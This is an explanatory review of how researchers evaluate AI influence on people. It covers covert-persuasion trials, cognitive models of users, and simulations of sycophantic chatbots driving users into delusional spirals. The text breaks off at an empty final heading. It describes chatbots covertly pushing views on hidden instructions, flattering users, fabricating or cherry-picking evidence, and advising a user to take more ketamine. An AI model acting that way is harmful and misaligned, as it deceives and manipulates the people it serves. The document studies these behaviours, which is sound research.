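# Cognitive models of people in the evaluation of AI influence

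## How AI influence is tested, and what a cognitive model of a person is

AI influence is a change in a person's beliefs, preferences or choices that an AI system causes. Users want much of this influence. They ask a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor or which of two loans is cheaper because they hope a good answer will change their minds. Some influence is unwelcome. A chatbot may agree with whatever the user already believes, which researchers call sycophancy, or push a political view because its operator told it to. Measuring such effects is part of alignment evaluation, which tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend. Influence is harder to test than most behaviour. A tester can check the code an AI system writes by running it, but influence happens inside the user, so testing it requires a user or a stand-in for one.

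An evaluator can test an AI's influence on real people. Failing that, the evaluator can read transcripts and guess at their effect, or use a stand-in for a person. Some stand-ins are language models that play a person or predict a person's responses. Others are explicit cognitive models, which are computational models in which a person's beliefs, goals and rules for updating beliefs or making choices are written down, so anyone can inspect them.

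### Trials with people

In the basic trial, a researcher asks participants how much they agree with a claim, has them talk to the AI system, and then asks again. The difference between the two answers is the belief shift. A control group talks about something else or reads static information, so the researcher can subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

Such trials now involve thousands of people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, used 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people to compare AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters, and found that the AI systems were more persuasive. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. They gave a Google model a covert goal in conversations about public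 policy, finance or health. The model's effects differed between topics and between countries, so a trial in one setting is weak evidence about its effects in another.

Ethics limits what these experiments can test. Akbulut and colleagues hold that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, and they measured low-stakes changes as a sign of what worse cases might look like. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) took a greater risk in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the increase. The design is tolerable in large part because of that reversal, so the method is limited to harms that a correction can undo and could not be used, for example, on a patient's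 decision to stop taking medication.

These trials may also be unrealistic, because participants are paid to talk about the chosen subject. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for persuasion of comparable strength outside experiments and found no evidence of it. A week later, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) published a field experiment on this point, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

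The researchers built a chatbot platform and had people use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. They then randomised 3,160 users for an eight-week experiment. One group got an assistant with a hidden instruction to add a sentence or two against the user's own position on universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everybody) when a conversation touched on jobs, money or automation, at most once per conversation. The rest kept the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

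Eight weeks of hints moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. One standard deviation is roughly the typical spread of people's answers. Expressed as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects are 1 percentage point for the hints, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 21 percentage points for the conversation.

The team e-mailed 4.97 million registered voters in three states to enrol 4,423 people, of whom 2,566 both entered the randomised stage and answered the final survey. Participants received $2 for each weekly survey, $4 for each treatment week with at least ten conversations, and $10 at the end. The final sample was still somewhat small for the effect found. By the usual power calculation, a trial needs about 4,400 people in the final survey to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 at the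 one-sided 5% level. The trial also fell behind schedule. After five weeks, only a third of the treated users had encountered the policy in a conversation, so the team added an economics story and suggested topics to everybody's home page to raise the share to 60%. The team estimates that reaching that share without those changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

Persuasion can fail because a message doesn't reach a person or because the person doesn't accept it, and the experiment separates the two. Four in ten treated users never encountered the message. Among those who did, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, which is double the overall figure but still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Missed exposure therefore explains only part of the gap between the covert and open conversations. A passing remark is also less persuasive than a conversation on the subject.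 The sentences that named the policy ran to a median of 54 words in the covert conversations and 212 in the open one.

A model that replaces the participants therefore has to cover both how people weigh arguments and which subjects they ordinarily raise with a chatbot. An account of how people weigh arguments might explain why a passing remark has so little effect, but it doesn't cover which subjects they raise.

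### Transcripts and stand-ins

Reading transcripts is far cheaper. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, can go through every conversation a chatbot has. Classifiers are now often language models themselves, and they are reliable enough to use for narrow jobs. Velez and colleagues used one during their experiment to label the assistant's remarks about basic income as natural or forced. When a forced remark came at the end of a reply, they removed it before the user saw it.

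Counting what a chatbot wrote does not reliably measure its effect on the reader. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues, such as appeals that bypass a person's reasoning, and found that their frequency did not consistently predict how far people's beliefs or behaviour changed. The eight-week experiment had a similar result. The researchers took users' ordinary conversations from the four weeks before treatment and replayed them with the covert instruction switched on, to predict who would later receive the most persuasion. The replay predicted exposure well. The third of users with the highest predicted exposure went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest. But users with more predicted exposure were no more persuaded than the others.

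A stand-in for a person is supposed to supply the human reactions that a test needs. It costs little to run, researchers can repeat the same conversation with it a thousand times with one sentence changed, and it can be used in tests that would be too harmful to run on people (setting aside any question about the welfare of language models themselves). But its reactions are only as good as its resemblance to people. Akbulut and colleagues make this objection to tests with simulated users, which are programs that play the user's part in a conversation. It also applies to simpler stand-ins. When Velez and colleagues wanted to know whether users would dislike more forceful persuasion, they scored replies with a reward model, a network that other researchers had trained to predict which answers people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. That result is informative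 to the extent that the network's scores track the preferences of these particular users, which has to be established separately.

An explicit cognitive model has the same burden of proof, but researchers can trace its failures. If the model's belief shifts too far after a conversation, they can examine the starting belief, the weight on the evidence and the rule for combining them, and change one while holding the others fixed.

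### Four families of explicit model

Bayesian updating revises the probability of a claim by how much better the evidence fits the claim than its rivals. For a claim H and evidence E, in terms of odds:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose a user gives a claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and a chatbot produces a study that is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true. The odds become 3 to 4, and the probability rises to 43%. This factor of three, the likelihood ratio, determines how much the odds change, and it depends on what the user thinks of the source. A user who believes the chatbot would have found a supporting study whether or not the claim was true should set the ratio to 1 and stay at 20%. Two people can therefore read the same sentence, both update correctly, and reach different probabilities.

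Beliefs are only half of a person, and a model also needs a rule for getting from beliefs and wishes to action. In Boltzmann-rational choice, people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option a rises with its value U(a):

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)), with the sum running over all available options b

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options are worth 1 and 2, the person chooses the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. This rule is also called softmax. For any positive β, it makes the most valuable option the most probable one. It therefore cannot describe someone who reliably picks the worse option, out of habit or because of how a screen presents it, unless the modeller concludes that the person values that option more.

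Bayesian theory of mind puts the two rules together. It is a model of how one agent infers another's beliefs and goals from what the other does. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave an early version:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

For each possible goal, the observer uses the Boltzmann rule to predict how someone with that goal would probably act, then favours the goals under which the observed actions were likely. In a test of this model, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze and judged which of three marked targets it was heading for. A version of the model in which goals can change along the way correlated with their average ratings at 0.97. In a second experiment, another 16 people judged afterwards what the dot had been aiming at earlier, and the correlation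 was 0.95.

Those correlations are very high, but they are less decisive than they look, because a crude rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards reached 0.96 and 0.91. The difference between the model and the rule came mainly from a minority of animations in which the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was informative, and people used the whole path, as the model did. When the model allowed only a single fixed goal, the best value of β for the first experiment's data was 0.5, which describes a very erratic agent. When goals could change, the best value was 2.0. The low β had been compensating for what the rest of the model left out. A low fitted β may therefore mean that a person is careless, or that the modeller has misunderstood what the person is trying to do.

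The 2009 model took for granted that the agent knows its surroundings. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, dropped that assumption. Their example is a student looking for lunch. He walks past the Korean food truck, goes round a building to a parking spot he could not see before, finds the Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had expected that truck round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears anywhere. Write A for his action, D for his desires, B0 and B1 for his beliefs before and after looking, B for the two together, V for what he sees and S for the actual situation. Then:

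P(B, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B1, D) × P(B1 | V, B0) × P(V | S) × P(B0, D, S)

From right to left, the observer starts with a guess about the student's mind and the world, then works out what the student would see, how that would change his beliefs, and what he would probably do next.

The model's output correlated with average human judgments at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs across 73 such scenarios. Averaging within seven broad types of scenario raises these figures to 0.97 and 0.91. In a second experiment, participants could not see where the food carts stood and had to infer it from the walker's path. The correlation there was 0.91. However, the judgments in the first experiment are averages over only 16 people, and the researchers excluded five further scenarios because the walker's behaviour was inconsistent with rational agency. Those are the cases where a model of rational agents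 would perform poorly. A heuristic based on the walker's motion also did about as well on beliefs (0.77), though it did much worse on desires (0.62) and in the second experiment (0.61), and it had to be refitted for each task. The better argument for the full model is that it uses one mechanism for all three kinds of judgment.

All of these correlations concern the people who watch, so they are not evidence that people who walk to food trucks plan in this way. A chatbot user is partly in the watcher's position, inferring from the replies what the chatbot has information about and what it is trying to achieve. The results are encouraging for modeling that inference, but an evaluator who wants to predict what the user will do next needs other evidence.

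The models so far let people reason for free, apart from some noise in their choices. Bounded rationality is reasoning as well as limited time, memory and attention allow, and Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned it into a recipe for building models. They start from a well-known embarrassment: human judgment departs systematically from logic, probability theory and the maximising of expected value. Their remedy is to charge for thinking. Out of the mental procedures h that a brain can run, the resource-rational one is

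h* = argmax over h of { E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of running h] }

where u is the value of the resulting belief or decision and the cost covers the time and mental effort spent. A modeller specifies the problem, lists the available mental operations with their costs, derives the best procedure, compares it with data, and revises the assumptions where it fails. One of their examples is a person who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The person may take the second gamble, which pays $5.50 or more in every case, without looking at the other five.

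The same arithmetic applies to checking what a chatbot has written. Suppose being right is worth 10 units to a user, trusting the chatbot gives an 80% chance of being right, and looking the matter up raises this to 95% but takes effort worth 2 units. Trusting is worth 8 and checking is worth 7.5, so the user trusts. This is sensible, but it means a chatbot can discourage checking by making it more laborious. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the persuasive advantage of AI systems to the speed at which they supply large quantities of information; coached human experts were equally persuasive when the AI had to write at human speed and length. This pattern would appear if readers had no time to check, but also if they were Bayesians who took every extra fact as extra evidence, so the finding alone is not enough to distinguish the two models.

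Lieder and Griffiths offer the approach as a method for turning assumptions about mental limits into precise models. They explicitly do not propose it as a new standard for judging how people ought to reason, and they write that it is still too early to know how close people come to the optimum.

### What a model is for, and how good it has to be

A cognitive model has three possible uses in an evaluation, and a model that suits one may not suit the others. One use is as a benchmark of sound reasoning, to estimate where a careful reasoner would have ended up after the same conversation. If the evidence in a transcript justifies raising confidence in a claim from 20% to 43% and participants end up at 80%, something other than the evidence moved them, or they misjudged how strong the evidence was. When the model is used this way, a gap between it and real people is the result of the test rather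 than evidence against the model.

The standard can also be how people ordinarily behave. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech that earlier researchers had fitted to people. In this model, a speaker commenting on, say, a friend's bad cake weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to be both, and chooses words by the softmax rule. Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights for language models and compared them with the human ones. Instructions to be informative or to be kind shifted the language models further than they shifted people.

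When a model is instead used to predict what real people do, any gap between its predictions and their behavior is an error in the model. A model that reproduces human mistakes is therefore better for this purpose than one that reasons well.

The third use of a cognitive model is to train an AI system, with the modelled person's reaction as the reward. Flaws in the model are most dangerous here, because training reinforces whatever earns reward, including behaviour that exploits those flaws. For example, a modelled user might treat every citation as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, however poor the source. A test with one citation per conversation might not reveal the mistake. But a chatbot trained on this user's reactions would learn to pile up citations, because ten of them raise the user's belief in a claim from 20% to above 99.9%. Real readers would react quite differently, which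 the model's output would not show.

Predictive validity, the match between a stand-in's behaviour and that of real people in situations it was not fitted to, also comes in grades. The lowest is predicting a person's next choice or answer from everything that came before. This can be very easy, since people's opinions mostly stay the same from one week to the next. Generating whole courses of behaviour that look human is harder, because each simulated answer becomes part of the input for the next, and a bias that is barely noticeable in one answer can grow over a long conversation until the behaviour no longer resembles any person's. The hardest is predicting the effect of an intervention, meaning how people would have behaved if the chatbot had acted differently.

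A model can predict people's answers well and still be wrong about how a change to the chatbot would affect them, as the basic-income experiment shows. None of the seven weekly surveys during the treatment period detected an effect of the covert instruction. A model that assumes nobody ever changes their mind would therefore have predicted the average effect in those surveys very well, but it would have missed the entire effect of 0.36 from the open conversation. A model tuned to open conversations would have predicted that figure correctly but overestimated the effect of eight weeks of covert hints by a factor of ten. The maze and food-truck models do somewhat better in the settings they were built for, because their predictions matched the changes in people's judgments when the researchers moved the walls and trucks. But a developer deciding whether to change a chatbot's instructions needs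 to know how that change will affect users, and a model's good record of predicting their next answer is not enough to show this.

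## An ideal Bayesian user and a flattering chatbot

In delusional spiralling, long conversations with a chatbot leave a person dangerously confident in an outlandish belief. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, and reports link the serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

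Sycophancy is often suspected of causing delusions in chatbot users, but researchers can't test this by using flattery to induce delusions in volunteers. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated the conversations instead in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They made the simulated user an ideal reasoner so that poor reasoning could not explain any delusion that followed.

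### One round of conversation

The user is unsure about a fact H, which is either 0 or 1. In the paper's example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 that they are dangerous. The truth is always H = 1. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she voices worry in 30% of rounds.
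2. The bot privately draws k pieces of evidence, which are like the day's headlines about vaccines. Each one points towards danger or towards safety.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability 1 − π it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π it gives whichever reply would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she just voiced, whether or not the reply is true.
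4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts from the new belief.

The number π is the bot's sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement of 50% to 70% for the leading models of the time, which they treat as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The bot only validates whatever the user said last. It has no access to the truth about vaccines and no plan to convince her of anything.

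The first user they study is naive. She assumes that π = 0, so she takes every reply for an honest random pick, but she otherwise reasons flawlessly. A catastrophic delusional spiral occurs if she reaches at least 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. The researchers started her at even odds, set k = 2, and simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

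### The naive user

Each piece of evidence points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. A message that favours the falsehood therefore multiplies the naive user's odds on it by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and a message that favours the truth divides them by 1.5. Her odds depend only on the surplus of one kind of message over the other, not on their order. The 99% confidence threshold corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5 to the power 11 is about 86 and to the power 12 is about 130, a surplus of 12 misleading messages takes her past it.

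Even an impartial bot will sometimes produce that surplus by chance. Each of its messages has a 40% probability of favouring the falsehood. The probability that the surplus ever reaches 12 is (2/3)^12, or 0.8%, and the probability that it does so within 100 rounds is about 0.7%.

At π = 1 the spiral rate is 0.5. The bot makes up evidence to match whatever the user last said, so its messages carry no information about vaccines. The user starts undecided, so chance determines which side her early remarks favor, and the bot's agreement makes her more likely to repeat them. Half of the conversations end with her nearly certain of the truth, and the other half with her nearly certain of the falsehood. Simulated users also split at π = 0.8, where some quickly learn the truth and others come to believe the falsehood. The spiral rate rises with π throughout, and is significantly above the impartial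 baseline even at π = 0.1.

The bot in these runs both flatters and fabricates. To separate the two effects, Chandra and colleagues ran a bot that fabricates at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also causes spirals, but significantly fewer at every π above zero. At π = 1, the random bot's messages amount to coin flips. The chance that 100 coin flips build up a surplus of 12 at some point is about 23%, against 50% for the flattering bot. Roughly half of the harm at that extreme would therefore occur without any flattery, because a user who treats noise as evidence can become convinced of something false by chance.

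### Flattery with true facts

An obvious remedy is to stop the bot from making things up. Chandra and colleagues tested a bot that reports only evidence it has drawn, but chooses the piece that best supports the user's opinion. This bot resembles a chatbot that cites real sources but is rewarded in training for pleasing people.

With two pieces of evidence to choose from, the effect of this selection is simple to calculate. When the user voices the falsehood, the bot can support her unless both pieces favour the truth, so it does so with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When she voices the truth, a misleading message gets through only if both pieces are misleading, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. Write q for her belief in the falsehood. For a bot that always flatters, the probability that the next message favours the falsehood is

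0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q

At q = 0.5 the chance of a misleading message is 0.40, the same as for an impartial bot. When q is lower, flattery helps her, because a user who already leans towards the truth hears more evidence for it than an impartial bot would give her. The chance passes one half at about q = 0.71, and beyond that point her belief drifts towards the falsehood, although every message is true. Three misleading messages in a row at the start raise her belief in the falsehood to 77%, and about one conversation in eleven starts that way.

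The same reasoning works for bots that flatter only some of the time. Following the probabilities through the model, with no limit on the number of rounds, gives these chances that a naive user ever reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood:

| | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that may fabricate | 0.8% | 31% | 50% |
| Bot limited to true facts | 0.8% | 6% | 15% |

A ban on fabrication therefore removes most of the danger but leaves a substantial part of it. In the simulations of 100 rounds, truthful bots also caused fewer spirals than fabricating ones, but the rate of spirals with truthful bots still rose significantly with π, from π = 0.1 upwards.

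That early rise seems to conflict with a later analysis. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the user's belief by its log-odds h, the logarithm of the odds on the delusional view, and let it change continuously. For a user with no initial leaning, their equation without outside evidence is

dh/dt = ah − 2r sinh(h)

Here a is the strength of the feedback, which is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery, and r is how strongly her scepticism pulls her back towards doubt. The function sinh(h) is close to h when h is small and grows much faster when h is large. If a is below 2r, flattery has no lasting effect and she returns to uncertainty. If a is above 2r, uncertainty becomes unstable and she settles into one of two firm convictions.

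The model of Chandra and colleagues also has thresholds for the average direction of the conversation. For a naive user, a fabricating bot can create a drift towards the falsehood only if π is above 1/6, and a truthful bot only if π is above 5/12. Below those values, the evidence on average moves her towards the truth whatever her current belief, but flattery weakens this effect, so an unlucky run carries her further towards the falsehood. Spirals at π = 0.1 happen this way, and an evaluator who looked only for a threshold would miss them.

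The equation is convenient for studying how a settled conviction might be dislodged. Ghosh and colleagues find that strong enough genuine evidence can dislodge it, and that true facts picked to suit the user act as extra feedback. But their model uses a parameter for how much the user likes flattery, where Chandra and colleagues model a chain of inference. Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user by setting that parameter close to zero, which makes the user safe by assumption. A model in which the user has to detect flattery is better for studying whether knowing about it protects anybody.

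### A user who suspects flattery

Chandra and colleagues give their informed user uncertainty about π as well as about vaccines. She starts with every value of π between 0 and 1 equally likely, and after each reply she revises both beliefs together. To do this she needs a model of the bot, and the bot's flattery is itself based on a model of a user. The researchers arrange these models in four levels:

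- Level 0 is an impartial bot, which reports a random piece of evidence and doesn't model anybody.
- Level 1 is the naive user, who interprets replies as if they came from the level-0 bot.
- Level 2 is the sycophantic bot, which works out which reply would please the level-1 user most.
- Level 3 is the informed user, who interprets replies as coming from a level-2 bot with an unknown π.

The informed user applies Bayesian theory of mind to the chatbot, as an observer does to the person walking among the food trucks. She infers how much the bot is flattering her from how closely its replies agree with her own remarks.

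In the first exchange, the inference protects her by making her discount agreement. Suppose she is undecided and voices worry about vaccines, and a bot that may fabricate agrees. Flattery would have produced the same reply, so her estimate of π rises from 0.5 to 0.56, and her odds that vaccines are dangerous rise by a factor of only 1.14. If the bot contradicts her instead, her estimate of π falls to 0.33 and those odds fall by the full factor of 1.5, because the bot could have contradicted her only by choosing its reply impartially.

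Flattery is harder to detect when the bot can state only true facts. Such a bot cannot always find a fact that supports the user's view, so its agreement makes her less suspicious. Her estimate of π rises only to 0.53, and the odds go up by a factor of 1.38.

In the simulations, informed users spiraled much less often than naive ones at every π. With a fabricating bot, their rate was significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and it declined from 0.6 onwards because heavy flattery is easier to detect. When the researchers combined both remedies, an informed user and a truthful bot, the rate stayed below that of naive users but was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Truthful bots misled informed users more often than fabricating bots did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection among true facts is harder to detect, and the arithmetic of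 the first exchange supports this.

With 10,000 conversations per setting, the simulation is large enough to detect a rise of about 0.3 percentage points at rates near 1%, so a rate can be "significantly" higher when the increase is small. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases as small, and reply that a small increase across a billion users still affects a great many people. That is true, but it is a different result from the naive user's 50% rate, and the paper's title covers both.

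### Persuading someone who knows the strategy

A bot could mislead even a perfect reasoner who knows exactly how it works, and Chandra and colleagues point to a known result in economics to explain why. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she always acquits. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report its outcome honestly.

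The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It then incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants. Half of these are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

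Bayes' rule allows this because it requires only that the judge's average belief after the evidence, across all outcomes, equal her belief before it. Here her belief in the defendant's guilt is 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the rest, which averages to 30%. The prosecutor gains by moving her belief exactly to the point where her decision changes.

The parallel with the chatbot is inexact in two ways. The prosecutor has a goal, whereas the sycophantic bot pushes the user towards truth or falsehood depending on what she happened to say. The prosecutor also cannot hide a result once he has it, but the bot hides one piece of evidence in every round. The hidden evidence is less of a problem for the informed user, because she knows the rule by which the bot selects evidence and can allow for it. Her average belief obeys the same constraint as the judge's, and this constraint limits how often a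 bot can deceive her.

### How much of the danger is a wrong model of the bot

Let O be the odds that the informed user gives to the falsehood at some point in the conversation. The next message m multiplies O by P(m | H = 0)/P(m | H = 1), where each probability takes into account everything she has seen and her remaining uncertainty about π. Assume that her model of the bot is correct and that the bot's π really is a draw from her prior. Since the truth is H = 1, the message m then arrives with probability P(m | H = 1), and her expected odds after it are

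Σ P(m | H = 1) × O × P(m | H = 0)/P(m | H = 1) = O × Σ P(m | H = 0) = O

with the sum running over all possible messages. Her own remarks drop out, because she draws them from her current belief in the same way whichever hypothesis is true. On average, then, the odds on the falsehood never move. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) contains the same short proof for posterior odds in general.

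Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a martingale which starts at 1 and never goes below zero has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching c. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009) explain this through gambling in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*. Someone who starts with one dollar, bets at fair odds and never risks more than that dollar has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever holding 99 dollars. The informed user starts at even odds (O = 1), and 99% confidence is O = 99. So the probability that she ever becomes 99% confident of the falsehood is at most 1/99, or 1.01%, however long the conversation lasts. The argument holds for any rule by which a bot might select or invent its messages, flattering or not, as long as she knows the rule.

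The same bound explains why the prosecutor does so well. The judge's starting odds on guilt are 3 to 7 and she convicts at even odds, so no one could get her to convict more than 3/7 of innocent defendants, and the prosecutor reaches that limit. If the judge required 99% confidence, the limit would be 0.43%. Persuasion therefore has much more power over a fully informed Bayesian who acts on modest confidence than over one who requires near-certainty.

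The 1/99 is an average over the user's prior on π, so the rate for a particular bot can exceed it. For π between 0.1 and 0.5, where Chandra and colleagues found significant increases with a fabricating bot, the average rate can still be at most 2.5%, because that range makes up 40% of her prior. If real chatbots all have π between 0.5 and 0.7, the bound rises to 5%. The bound also depends on her initial belief. If she already gives the falsehood 80% probability, her odds are 4 to 1 and the bound becomes 4/99.

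With a fabricating bot, the naive user's chance of ever spiralling is 31% at π = 0.5 and rises with π, so it averages more than 15% over all values of π. A correct model of the bot would lower that average to 1% or less, so more than nine-tenths of her risk comes from her false assumption about the bot. For bots limited to true facts, the share is over two-thirds. Part of the remaining risk is unrelated to sycophancy, because she would still spiral 0.8% of the time with an impartial bot that she knew to be impartial.

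The paper's first recommendation, that spiralling should not be seen as a symptom of lazy or irrational thinking, needs qualifying. The naive user does reason correctly from her premises, but one of them gives flattery a probability of exactly zero, so even a hundred rounds of unbroken agreement cannot make her suspicious. Many people would hesitate to call her ideal. The simulations show that a single wrong belief about the source is enough to cause a spiral, which is still useful to know about users who think of a chatbot as a neutral reference work.

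It doesn't follow that a warning label would remove nine-tenths of the danger. The informed user knows the bot's two strategies in full, knows how reliable each piece of evidence is, and can carry out a demanding joint inference after every reply. A label conveys only that chatbots sometimes flatter. Torres came to suspect this and kept spiralling, as did Allan Brooks, whose chatbot had persuaded him that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Some people in the studies that Chandra and colleagues cite noticed the flattery and accepted it as valid or even welcome. Such users need to give the bot's agreement less weight, and suspecting flattery doesn't by itself make them do so.

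### Is the ideal Bayesian an upper bound?

Chandra and colleagues call their ideal users a theoretical upper bound on the robustness we can expect from humans. They argue that if a perfect reasoner is vulnerable, we should not be surprised that ordinary people are. That inference is reasonable, but the naive user's robustness is not an upper bound, because a person who ignores the chatbot altogether never spirals.

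Discounting messages only partly also helps against a truthful bot that always flatters. Suppose a naive user gives each message half its proper weight on the log-odds scale, so that it multiplies her odds by √1.5, about 1.22. She then needs a surplus of 23 misleading messages to reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, where the exact Bayesian needs 12, and her chance of ever reaching it is 8% instead of 15%. The discounting also slows her learning from an impartial bot, with which she takes 115 rounds on average to become 99% sure of the truth, compared with 60 for the exact Bayesian. It gives her no lasting protection from a bot that always fabricates. That bot's messages give her no evidence of the truth, so in a conversation without a time limit she still ends up deluded half the time.

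Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) studied this problem in statistics in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They raised the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, at η = 0 the data have no effect, and the cautious user above has η = 0.5. In their regression problems, the assumed model had the wrong noise, and ordinary Bayesian updating settled on needlessly complicated curves that predicted badly. A learning rate well below 1, about 0.4 in one example, fixed the predictions. Their data were random rather than chosen to please anyone, so the numbers don't carry over to chatbots. But in both settings, Bayes' rule is the best way to learn from evidence if one's account of where the evidence comes from is right, and there is no general reason to expect full-strength updating to be the safest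 policy when that account is wrong.

Whether real people update too little depends on how strong the evidence is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people single signals of 16 different strengths. People updated too little on signals that were right more than two-thirds of the time and too much on signals that were right less than three-fifths of the time. They treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. They showed no clear bias between three-fifths and two-thirds, and the messages in the simulated conversations are at the lower edge of that range.

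In a further treatment, people reacted too little to the number of signals they received. A long conversation with a flattering chatbot consists of many messages that are each weak evidence, so a user might overrate every reply and still underrate a hundred of them together. Real flattery also includes much that isn't evidence, such as the praise of the user's importance documented in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). The naive Bayesian could therefore be more or less robust than people, and researchers have to test people to find out which.

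The informed user is a better candidate for an upper bound, but only on overall accuracy. Under her own prior, no other way of updating gives her more accurate beliefs on average. But someone who cares only about avoiding one particular delusion can always do better at that by refusing to learn.

### What the simulation can do that a trial cannot

The simulation spared volunteers from harm and gave Chandra and colleagues control that no experimenter has over a real conversation. They could change π without changing anything else, make the bot fabricate without flattering or flatter without fabricating, and choose whether the user knew about flattery. They could also set the user's suspicion of the chatbot directly in code, whereas a researcher running a trial can influence a participant's suspicion with a warning and must then try to measure it.

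Rare outcomes are another reason to simulate. A trial with the usual 80% power to detect an increase in the spiral rate from 0.7% to 1% would need about 14,700 people in each group, each completing a hundred rounds. The simulation covered 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates.

Because the model is explicit, an evaluator can also use it to reason about chatbots that nobody has built yet, whereas a trial yields results only for the chatbots tested. The 1/99 bound holds for every possible chatbot strategy, as long as the user starts undecided and understands the bot. Because the bound depends on that understanding, it is worth measuring how far real users' picture of a chatbot differs from what the chatbot does.

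## Tests of the Bayesian account on people

The naive simulated user reasons well but mistakes a flattering selection of evidence for a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths (2026) made a more general version of this argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and tested it on 557 people.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

Their user has seen some initial data d0 and gives each hypothesis h the probability p(h | d0). One round of conversation then runs as follows:

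1. The user names a hypothesis h*, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs.
2. The chatbot draws an example d1 from p(d | h*), meaning the kind of example that would turn up if h* were true.
3. The user takes d1 for an example from the real world and updates by Bayes' rule.

To find her average belief after the round, Batista and Griffiths average over every hypothesis she might name and every example she might get. The overall probability of getting d1 is the sum of p(d1 | h*) p(h* | d0) over all h*. The denominator of her Bayes' rule is the same sum, so the two cancel:

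E[p(h | d0, d1)] = Σ p(d1 | h) p(h | d0) = p(h | d0), with the sum running over all possible examples d1

Suppose she gives hypothesis A 70% and its rival B 30%, and a certain kind of example turns up 80% of the time under A and 40% under B. The chatbot produces that kind of example with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%. Her belief in A rises to 82% if it does and falls to 44% if it doesn't, so her average belief stays at 70%, whichever hypothesis is true. An honest chatbot would draw its examples from the world, and with enough of them she would settle on the hypothesis that predicts them best.

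Each user nevertheless becomes more confident, because examples drawn from a single hypothesis keep favouring it. The probability of any sequence of examples is the same whether a user sticks to her first guess or names a new one each round in line with her current beliefs. Out of 100 such users, about 70 end up certain of A and 30 certain of B, even though the group as a whole has learned nothing.

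### The rule-discovery experiment

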